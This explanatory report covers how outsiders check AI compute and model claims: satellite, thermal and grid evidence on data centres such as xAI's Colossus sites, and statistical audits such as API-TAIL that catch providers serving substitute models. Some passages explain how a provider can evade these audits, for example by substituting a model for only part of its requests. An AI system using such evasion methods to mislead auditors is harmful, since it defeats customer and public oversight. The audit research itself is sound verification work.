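This conclusion holds even if the cooling estimate is badly wrong. Multiplying 350 megawatts by the usual error factor of 1.4 gives 490 megawatts. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be up to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, which would give 700 megawatts. Unless the analysts had overlooked a lot of equipment, the site could not have been running a gigawatt of computing. Musk was announcing a launch, though the pictures would not contradict him if he was describing the site's eventual size.

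More detailed figures later appeared in SpaceX's S-1, the document that a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's filing covers the site because its chips now belong to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI matched the filing's three batches of processors to satellite pictures:

| Batch in the filing | Processors | "Compute power" in the filing | Date of Epoch AI's estimate | Total IT power by then |
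|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 19 October 2025 | 239 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 6 April 2026 | 490 MW |
| Next phase of expansion | At least 220,000 GB300s | More than 400 MW | 15 June 2026 | 946 MW |

The last column follows from the third. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers alone, so it multiplies by the IT overhead of 1.14 to include the rest of the computing equipment:

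210 × 1.14 = 239

(210 + 220) × 1.14 = 490

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946

The same processors can perform at most 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

The filing also shows that the site was far from running 550,000 processors in January. The 110,000 processors need 210 megawatts of server power, or about 1.9 kilowatts each. With IT overhead included, 550,000 would need nearly 1,200 megawatts. The site's 350 megawatts of cooling could support about 160,000 at most. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the site still had only the first 110,000 processors on 13 January.

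The 946-megawatt estimate is much less independent than the January finding, because it is the company's own figure plus 14 percent. The pictures mainly helped to establish when the equipment was in place. For June, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the electricity supply about 900. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, put the gas turbines visible in mid-May at about 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates are both slightly below 946, but well within the margin of error. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, the cooling estimate fits anything from about 610 to 1,190 megawatts. This is good evidence that a large expansion took place, but it can't distinguish 946 megawatts from 800, and no picture could show whether the last 220,000 processors had arrived.

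Epoch AI's forecasts for Colossus 2 have a mixed record. In November 2025 it expected the site to reach a gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026. But it later estimated that the site had 490 megawatts of IT power on 6 April, which implies less than 700 megawatts for the whole facility even with a peak PUE of 1.4. The forecast was more than a month too early.

In January the group changed the date to May. The new date was probably about right if the group meant total facility power, since 946 megawatts of IT power in mid-June implies well over a gigawatt for the facility. If the group meant IT power, the site was still slightly short of a gigawatt in mid-June. Musk's forecast of 1.5 gigawatts by April was much further off.

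The November forecast also gave Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The June estimate is a fifth lower, and the timeline shows no further increase until 25 February 2027. Epoch AI projects that by then the site will have 1,531 megawatts of IT power and 1.82 million H100-equivalents, but permanent cooling for only about 1,390 megawatts, so the forecast depends on mobile coolers for the rest. Expansion may also slow under new management. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that Musk has put a team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centres, and that they are taking a very different approach.

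### Construction delays seen from orbit

Satellite images are especially useful during construction. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel and add a roof before they install most of the cooling equipment, and each stage is visible from above. An analyst can compare the latest stage with the company's schedule without knowing anything about the chips.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground at Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 satellite picture from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so the Federation of American Scientists judges the statement accurate. Satellite pictures contradict Khazna's later announcement that the steel structures were complete, unless the company meant steel that was ready in a factory but not yet standing, which no photograph of the site could disprove.

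The promised opening in the third quarter of 2025 is easier to judge. A satellite image from 13 November 2025 showed that the roof was still unfinished. Khazna had allowed 15 months for the project, although most data centres take 18 to 30.

In November 2026 journalists used satellite pictures to investigate why Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion on capital projects between July and September, $5 billion less than planned. *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (Moadel, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying some "third-party capacity deliveries" were late. Microsoft did not name the suppliers. Business Insider then published an analysis by the research firm Aterio that pointed to two of them, IREN and Nebius, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

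IREN is building four data centres for Microsoft in Texas under a $9.7 billion contract. A picture from 21 October showed that the fourth, Horizon 4, had neither backup generators nor cooling systems. This is strong evidence that the building was not about to open, but weaker evidence that its delay explains Microsoft's $5 billion spending shortfall. The shortfall was in the quarter that ended on 30 September, and IREN was aiming to finish Horizon 4 in December. A delay there could explain the shortfall only if Microsoft had expected the building, or planned to pay for its equipment, before December. The Information's unnamed sources linked delays at IREN's Texas site to the lower spending, but Moadel notes that it is unclear how much of the shortfall those delays caused.

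On 5 November IREN postponed a revenue target that depended on the Microsoft contract. The date moved from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest. IREN said that Microsoft had asked for changes to the network design, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. Satellite images cannot check this explanation, because the network is inside the building. But a network change does not obviously explain why Horizon 4 had no cooling or generators two weeks earlier, so it may not be the only cause of the delay.

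Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* describes a 12 July picture of the Nebius site in Vineland, New Jersey, in which several new chillers were on the ground but did not appear to be connected. Epoch AI therefore left its estimate of IT power at 50 megawatts. An analyst who counted every chiller in the picture would have overestimated the site's working capacity.

Aterio expects that about 140 megawatts of capacity at the site may slip to 2027. The likely reason is that DataOne, which is building the site for Nebius, had trouble getting approval for its original choice of generators and then for a switch to fuel cells, ServerNews reports. This explanation comes from Aterio's account of the permits, not from satellite images.

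Some firms sell this kind of analysis to investors. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* compares construction progress with opening dates from companies' statements to investors or an industry database. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 are behind that pace. SynMax finds that Microsoft's timelines are the most ambitious relative to visible progress. A late start is a warning sign, though not proof that a project will finish late, because construction speeds vary. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that xAI built in six months at Colossus 2 what took Abilene's developers 15 months.

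Totals for the whole industry are more disputed. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis says this is far too low. Using its own image-recognition model, trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite pictures, it counts more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis sells its data instead of publishing it, so outsiders cannot easily check which buildings it counts.

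### What the pictures leave out

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from above. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot observe chips directly, but replies that pictures can still verify construction and visible equipment, and can support broad estimates of capacity.

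Colossus 2 provides evidence for both positions. The most precise figures for its processors came from a share filing, as Heim and Pilz might have predicted. But satellite images were enough to show, without a chip count, that the site could not run a gigawatt of computing in January. Images are therefore more useful for testing a claim about maximum capacity than for counting chips.

Satellite images also reveal little about who is using a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha data centre. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, but this information comes from reports of deals between the companies. Nor do the images show how the companies divide the chips. The same building could be used to train a new model one week and answer customers' requests the next, with no change to the roof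 or the equipment around it.

The cooling method does not work for some designs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, though the group expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space. Other data centres keep water-cooled chillers indoors. For such sites, the Federation suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof went on, could show how many rows of computer racks the builders were planning.

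## Heat, exhaust and electricity: telling whether equipment is running

A generator looks the same in a daylight picture whether it is on or off, so an observer has to detect something that changes when it starts up, such as heat, exhaust gas or electric current. xAI's sites in and around Memphis are the best-documented cases, because the company powered them with gas turbines that stand outdoors and give off a lot of heat.

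### What a thermal camera picks up

Hotter objects emit more infrared radiation, so they look brighter in a thermal camera's images. A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine driving a generator. When it is running, its exhaust leaves the stack at several hundred degrees Celsius, while the stack of a turbine that has been idle for a day is about as warm as the air. To see how many turbines are running, an observer counts the bright stacks and compares that number with the turbines in an ordinary photograph. Observers use aeroplanes and drones for this because free satellite heat maps, with pixels of about 100 metres, are too coarse to show individual stacks.

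The count can mislead in several ways:

| Situation | Effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A turbine has just stopped and its metal is still warm | The count of running units is too high | Fly again a few hours later, or look for hot gas rising from the stack |
| The operator runs units in rotation | The count is right for that moment but misses units used at other times | Fly at different hours and on different days |
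| The flight coincides with a test or a power cut | The moment is not typical | Compare with operating records |
| A stack is small, or the camera has a poor view into it | The unit looks dim, and the observer may miss it | Photograph it from another angle and read off temperatures |

How much these errors matter depends on the claim. Suppose an official says that 15 of 35 turbines are running and a flight finds 30 hot. Rotating which units run cannot explain the difference, because it doesn't change how many run at once. But if a flight finds only 10 hot, any of the other 25 may have been running the day before.

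### Thirty-three hot turbines in Memphis

xAI began installing turbines at its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, soon after the project's announcement in June 2024. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group representing opponents of the turbines, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the department had none. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* also cites the department as confirming that the turbines had no air permit. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15.

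Aerial photographs that SELC published in April showed 35 turbines, which could generate 422 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. Days later, Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running. SELC then sent up a photographer with a thermal camera, on 24 April by its own timeline. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

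Some readers thought the picture was less clear than that. In *XAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, a Hacker News discussion, one reader counted eight very hot sources and about twenty much smaller ones, and guessed that the bright ones were bigger turbines. That is plausible, but a dim source could also be a turbine that was cooling down.

For the mayor to be right, though, the operator would have had to shut down 18 of the 33 hot turbines shortly before the aeroplane arrived, so that they were off but still warm. This is possible, for example if the site had just switched to grid power, but nobody seems to have offered that explanation. A second pass later that day would have settled the question by showing whether those turbines had cooled.

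A hot stack also doesn't show how much electricity a turbine is producing. At full output, 33 turbines of average size would generate about 400 megawatts. xAI had asked the local utility for 300 megawatts for the whole site, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so many of the turbines were probably running well below full output. The flight is strong evidence against the mayor's count, but it doesn't show much about how heavily the data centre was being used.

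### What xAI had permission to do

Data Center Dynamics and Bisnow reported in the spring of 2025 that xAI already had permission for 15 turbines when the photographs showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists later dated a permit for 15 temporary turbines to 2024.

Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter sent to xAI on behalf of the civil-rights organisation NAACP, cites the permit application that an xAI affiliate filed in January 2025. The health department issued the permit on 2 July 2025, the Tri-State Defender reported. Accounts that contradict this record probably mistook the application for a permit.

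In April, therefore, xAI had no air permit for any of the 35 turbines. The photographs showed a breach only if the turbines needed permits. The Federation's account incorrectly implies that they showed xAI exceeding its limit by 20 turbines.

xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that they did not, because "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year", as quoted by Willison (2025), in *‘How come I can’t breathe?'*. According to the NAACP, the health department relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers things like construction equipment. Thermal images cannot settle a legal argument of this kind, though dated photographs could show whether a turbine had outstayed its 364 days.

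On 17 June 2025 SELC notified xAI that the NAACP intended to sue, and the company then removed the unpermitted turbines. SELC also appealed against the July permit and the department's treatment of the earlier turbines. In December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, without deciding whether the exemption was valid.

### Southaven

xAI placed the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 29 July 2025 the state's environmental regulator agreed that they were exempt from permits on two conditions. Each had to stay on its trailer, and each had to leave within 12 months. The first turbines arrived on 1 August. An outsider could test the second condition with dated pictures, but only by identifying individual units, since a new trailer of the same model would look identical from above.

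Earthjustice's letter draws on emails between xAI's consultant and the regulator, obtained through public records requests, so readers can compare what the company told the state with what the cameras recorded. On 31 October an aerial photograph showed 18 turbines, the number the consultant had given. A thermal image from the same day showed at least nine running.

A few days later the consultant wrote that all the units of the two main models "are operating with" certain pollution controls. This could mean they were all running, or only that the controls were on whenever a unit ran. The thermal image can't show which is true, because its count of nine is a minimum for one moment on one day.

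In late January 2026, Evan Simon, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, flew a thermal drone over the trees from the backyard of a resident across the street. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines then on site were running. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, Simon checked this by having three experts review the images, including Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Floodlight treated 15 as a minimum.

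The consultant had told the regulator in December that 18 turbines were operational and that nine new ones would not run until they had pollution controls. Finding 15 hot turbines is consistent with this statement. Matching each hot stack to a unit on the consultant's list would be a stronger test, because a hot stack on one of the nine new turbines could show that it had started running, though not whether it had pollution controls.

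The date of the footage mattered as much as the count because the EPA had issued a rule earlier that month reaffirming that portable turbines need permits. (SELC dates the rule to 9 January and Floodlight to 15 January.) The drone footage, taken nearly two weeks after the later date, showed that xAI was still running turbines without permits. The Mississippi regulator did not dispute this, so the argument from then on was about the law. The regulator referred to "the turbines currently operating" at Southaven and said that they remained exempt under state law, which the EPA's rule had not changed.

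### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging they had installed and run turbines at Southaven without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. In May it asked the court to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. The state had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent turbines, which were separate from the temporary ones. By the summer there were 59 unpermitted turbines, at least 57 of them in Southaven, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

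In June the Justice Department intervened on the company's side, and the Defense Department described the data centre as critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 19 October the court refused the Justice Department's bid to end the case. Four days later the department asked for a declaration that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*).

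On 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling allows the suit to proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The government has appealed over the handling of its request to join the case (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

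The ruling removes much of xAI's legal defence, and the thermal images and emails make it hard to deny that the turbines ran. But it took 15 months from the first turbine's arrival at Southaven for a court to reject the exemption, while the first pictures of turbines running there came only three months after installation.

### Exhaust plumes and air quality

Methane, the main component of natural gas, absorbs infrared radiation at particular wavelengths. An optical gas-imaging camera filters out most other wavelengths, making otherwise invisible plumes visible. On 13 May 2025, Sharon Wilson of the environmental group Oilfield Witness filmed large plumes above the Memphis turbines. DeSmog reported that the plumes contained large volumes of unburned methane. Tim Doty, a retired Texas regulator, reviewed the video and thought the plume was significant and appeared to be drifting off the site.

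The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce had said in early May that the turbines were "being demobilized". It had also said that about half of the remaining turbines would keep running until a second substation was ready, so the video, which shows gas still burning, doesn't contradict it. The video doesn't measure how much methane the turbines released. Exhaust can show up on these cameras because it is hot, so the footage is better evidence that turbines were running than of how much unburned gas they released. Measuring the unburned gas would require sampling the gas in the stack and recording how fast it was flowing.

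Air-quality measurements are even harder to tie to one site. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, but so do cars, lorries and other power plants, and wind mixes the emissions. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, with peaks in late 2024. Weather or traffic could easily produce a change that small. Monitors on both sides of the site would provide better evidence if readings were compared as the wind changed and as turbines switched on and off. Operating records or repeated thermal flights would be needed to establish when the turbines were running.

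Some pollution figures are calculated rather than measured. The NAACP says that the 27 Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In their notice letter, its lawyers say they estimated the turbines' potential emissions from manufacturers' specifications and rates supplied by xAI's consultant. The consultant gave 25 parts per million for the larger TM2500 turbines, while xAI's permit application gave 2 parts per million for smaller ones with catalytic controls. The lawyers acknowledge that no public monitoring data exist to confirm the rates.

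### A million sensors in American homes

Large data centres may also leave traces in their neighbours' electricity. Mains voltage in the United States rises and falls 60 times a second, ideally as a smooth wave. Equipment that draws current unevenly, including many computer power supplies, distorts the wave. Engineers describe the distortion as a set of smaller waves, called harmonics, at multiples of the main frequency. Total harmonic distortion (THD) compares their combined strength with that of the main wave:

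THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

V₁ is the voltage of the main wave and the other terms are the voltages of the harmonics. If the main wave is 120 volts and the harmonics combine to 6 volts, THD is 5 percent. High distortion over a long period can damage appliances and grid equipment.

About a million of Whisker Labs' Ting plug-in home sensors now record total harmonic distortion, according to EC&M's *Understanding Total Harmonic Distortion* (2024). Bloomberg compared readings from about 770,000 sensors with the locations of data centres, according to All About Industries' *AI data centers strain the quality of the power grid*. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data-centre activity, and 3.7 million people live in the worst-affected areas, according to Data Center Dynamics. CleanTechnica reports that more than a third of the sensors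 around Chicago had high average readings over nine months.

heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that utilities questioned the analysis and said distortion in their own measurements was within industry standards. Both sets of measurements could be right, because a utility may measure at a substation, while a Ting sensor plugs into a household socket, where the home's appliances also affect the reading. But the utilities have an interest in the result, and their general assurance is hard to check against readings from hundreds of thousands of homes.

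The "more than half" figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of homes with sensors are near data centres. If half are, homes near data centres are hardly more likely than others to have the worst distortion, but if only a quarter are, they are at least three times as likely. Data centres also cluster around large cities, where old grid equipment, electric cars and solar panels might contribute to the distortion.

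A more convincing test would compare the same homes before and after a data centre opened, with homes farther away as a control. Even then, the sensors could show that a large load was nearby, but not which company was running it or what it was being used for. They are more useful for testing a utility's claim that power quality is fine than for testing a company's claim about its computing.

### What electricity draw can reveal

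A data centre's electricity draw is the most direct sign of how heavily it is being used. Dividing the draw by the most the facility could use gives a rough measure of how much of its capacity is in use. A site that can use 300 megawatts but draws 150 is at half its capacity, which could mean that half the chips are running at full speed while the others are off, or that all of them are running at a moderate rate. Idle servers also use some electricity, so the ratio can overstate how much computing is going on.

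The turbines at Southaven offer a rough example. The nine that were visibly running on 31 October 2025 were five of one model and four of another. Using the higher of two sets of capacities that xAI's consultant gave the state, they could generate at most:

(5 × 16.5) + (4 × 25) = 182.5 megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power by then. If the nine turbines were its only source of electricity, the site could not have been running at full capacity. But the thermal image gives only a minimum number of turbines, and the site may also have had grid power or batteries. An electricity meter reading would avoid these problems.

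Power readings taken every second or faster might also show whether a site was training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall in step. It may also drop sharply when the run stops to save its progress or recover from a fault. Serving customers involves many separate requests, which should produce a smoother load that follows daily patterns of use.

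Power swings do not always distinguish training from serving customers. Some training now consists largely of having a model generate answers and scoring them, which could look much like serving customers. A site may do both kinds of work at once, and an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or by running meaningless calculations on idle chips. A strong, regular pulse would be good evidence of synchronised work such as training, but its absence would not rule training out. Hourly or monthly electricity totals would average out the pulses.

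Outsiders rarely have access to such readings. The data centre's operator has the most detailed ones, and the utility meters the power drawn from the grid. The public usually gets only occasional totals, such as those the Memphis utility announced for Colossus 1. Power monitoring under an international agreement would therefore need the cooperation of utilities, or intelligence about their records.

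On-site turbines further limit what an observer can learn from utility records, because their electricity need not pass through a utility's meter. The gas supplier would know how much fuel the site bought, which gives a rough estimate of how much electricity the turbines produced. An air permit can require emissions monitoring, but the temporary turbines at Southaven ran without a permit.

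## Statistical tests of which model a provider is serving

Heat and electricity use can show that chips are busy, but not which model they are running. A customer who wants to know whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model usually has only the text of the replies as evidence. The substitute may be a smaller model or a compressed copy of the one the provider claims to serve. This compression, called quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

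Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model a provider is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family or developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Meta's Llama usually made it identify itself as Llama. Standard exams are not much more reliable. On one general-knowledge exam, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84 percent and the original 78.17.

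The customer also cannot rely on an exact match with a reference copy. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the provider's software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so two copies of a model should write the same text given the same prompt. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, the services' replies never exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves. They attribute this to small differences in how GPUs and serving software do the calculations. Auditors therefore collect many replies and look for differences in the overall pattern.

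### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way of asking whether two sets of data come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. Collect replies. The auditor sends 25 prompts, such as requests to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collects about ten replies to each from the provider and ten from a reference copy.
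2. Measure similarity. A program lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character.
3. Calculate a distance between the two sets:

   distance = average similarity within the provider's set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

4. Find out what chance would produce. The program shuffles all the replies into two new sets at random and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the real distance is larger than 99 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the endpoint, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

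If both sets come from the same model, a provider's reply should resemble the reference replies as much as it resembles the provider's other replies, so the distance will be close to zero.

In trials with known changes and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for compressed or watermarked models. Complete swaps between the 13 models in the trial were easier to detect. The test missed about a quarter of the swaps between some members of the Llama family and detected all the others.

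In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference copy. They flagged eleven: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 endpoints had matched a reference copy, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced about 0.3 flags, so chance cannot explain eleven.

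The test does not show what caused the differences. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference copy about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. A swapped model could explain this, but so could the right model running at a lower temperature than the customer requested, which can make answers repetitive. In the published samples, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year all three times it was asked to continue a passage that broke off in a book title, while the reference copy's answers varied.

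A pass is also hard to interpret. Together AI disclosed that it used compression, and was one of only two companies in the audit to disclose changes likely to affect replies, yet all its endpoints passed. Either the company did not compress those models or the test did not detect the compression. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company did not see the work before publication.

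Providers have since moved to newer models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But each audit cost less than a dollar, which an ordinary customer could afford.

### Sending each prompt only once

Ten copies of the same prompt look unusual, so a provider can recognise the test and answer it with the model it claims to serve. Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid this repetition in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). They collect one reply from the provider to each of 100 ordinary prompts, and 100 replies to each prompt from a reference copy of the model.

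The auditor scores each reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the reference model. At each step, the reference model lists all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' positions on those lists. The auditor then ranks the provider's reply among 100 replies from the reference model to the same prompt. If the models are identical, the provider's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly, and bunching suggests that something has changed.

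Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's detection rate over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three models, the rank-based test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, somewhat better than the two-sample test's 0.21 to 0.63. For 8-bit copies of two of the models, Gemma and Mistral, which need half the memory of the originals, neither test scored above 0.09, hardly better than flagging endpoints at random 5 percent of the time.

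The two-sample test flagged a copy of Mistral 7B hosted on Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19 percent. The results differed because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the beginning of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and ruined the two-sample test's character-by-character comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the two-sample test's rate fell to 21 percent.

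Cai and colleagues argue that such false alarms are a general problem. They point to large distances between copies of the same model, even when one copy comes from Together AI, which they consider reputable. They attribute these distances to differences in serving software. In doing so, they assume that Together AI was serving the right model, which an audit is supposed to check. But the missing space and the replies that failed to match at temperature zero make their explanation believable.

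They also found that dishonest providers could escape the two-sample test by substituting another model for only some requests. When a simulated provider sent 20 percent of requests to an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so a flag gives the auditor almost no evidence of whether the provider is cheating.

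### API-TAIL: counting replies that don't fit

In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies present a newer test that tries to solve both problems. It is based on the observation that an honest provider's settings affect all its replies in a similar way, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out.

The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs each reply through a reference copy of the advertised model, noting the probability that the model gave to each token in the reply. The surprisal of a token measures how unexpected it was:

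surprisal = −log(probability)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Some points in a text are hard to predict whichever model writes it, so the auditor subtracts the average surprisal that the model would expect at that point, known as the entropy. Adding up the differences over the whole reply gives its excess surprisal, S. The auditor also adds up the variance of the surprisal at each token to get V, and divides:

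z = S ÷ √V

Suppose the surprisals in a reply add up to 142, the expected total under the model is 100, and V is 144. Then z is 42 ÷ 12, or 3.5. If the advertised model wrote the reply at the temperature used in the calculation, z should roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, and only about one reply in 740 should score above 3.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's actual temperature, though, which may differ from the one requested. A higher temperature makes every reply look more surprising, so the auditor recalculates all 200 scores for each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. This adjustment also partly corrects for other settings, such as penalties for repetition.

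At the chosen temperature, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the reference copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which include different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt (an instruction placed before the customer's message). For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 audits of an honest provider and finds the count that 95 percent of them do not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

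In the company's experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 odd replies out of 200. The bell curve alone predicts about 0.3, so some honest configurations produce far more odd replies than expected. If a provider substitutes another model for 10 percent of its replies, about 20 of the 200 come from that model, and 6 to 9 odd replies are enough for a flag, depending on the threshold.

The legitimate configurations also include some compressed copies of the model. API-TAIL therefore tests whether a provider is serving a different model, and customers should not rely on it to detect compression.

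### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested it on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. They ran each audit with short replies of up to 30 tokens and again with ordinary replies of up to 400. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 0.069, and most rates were close to zero.

Mei and colleagues judged these providers honest based on their documentation, the compression they advertised and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the servers, so if a provider was secretly substituting models and the test missed it, the miss would count as a correct pass.

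To measure the detection rate, they mixed replies from a substitute with replies from their own copy of the advertised model. With 10 percent substitution and 200 requests, the results were:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Detection rate, short replies | Detection rate, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
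| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detection rate is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The three lower rates all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous, same-sized version of the advertised model. Doubling the requests to 400 raises two of these rates to 0.62 and 0.71.

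In the third, with long replies from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL has a detection rate of only 0.07 even when a quarter of the replies come from the substitute, and more requests do not help. The test detected the same model much more easily when an outside provider served it, so the platform's default settings are probably responsible. They may make the old model's text unusually predictable, which the test would miss because it counts only replies that are more surprising than expected. A provider that found such settings could use a substitute for a quarter of its replies with little chance of being detected by this test.

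When Mei and colleagues set thresholds for the two older tests using the same legitimate configurations, neither test detected any 10 percent substitution in the short-reply experiments. TokenRhythm designed the new test and adapted the older ones, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But the company fixed the configurations, thresholds and comparisons before scoring the replies, which made it harder to choose ones that favored its own test.

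The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of short-reply audits. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt to every request. The test flagged its endpoint in 79 percent of short-reply audits and 99 percent of long-reply audits, even with a default system prompt on the list. Mei and colleagues had left this endpoint out of the 26, so the 0.069 figure doesn't apply to providers that add their own system prompts.

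An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in provider charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU. But the auditor needs the model's parameters, so the method works only for open-weight models.

### Unofficial resellers of closed models

Testers can still check a closed model if they can use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. This is useful for checking resellers, which are popular in countries where companies such as OpenAI do not offer their services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers "shadow APIs". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

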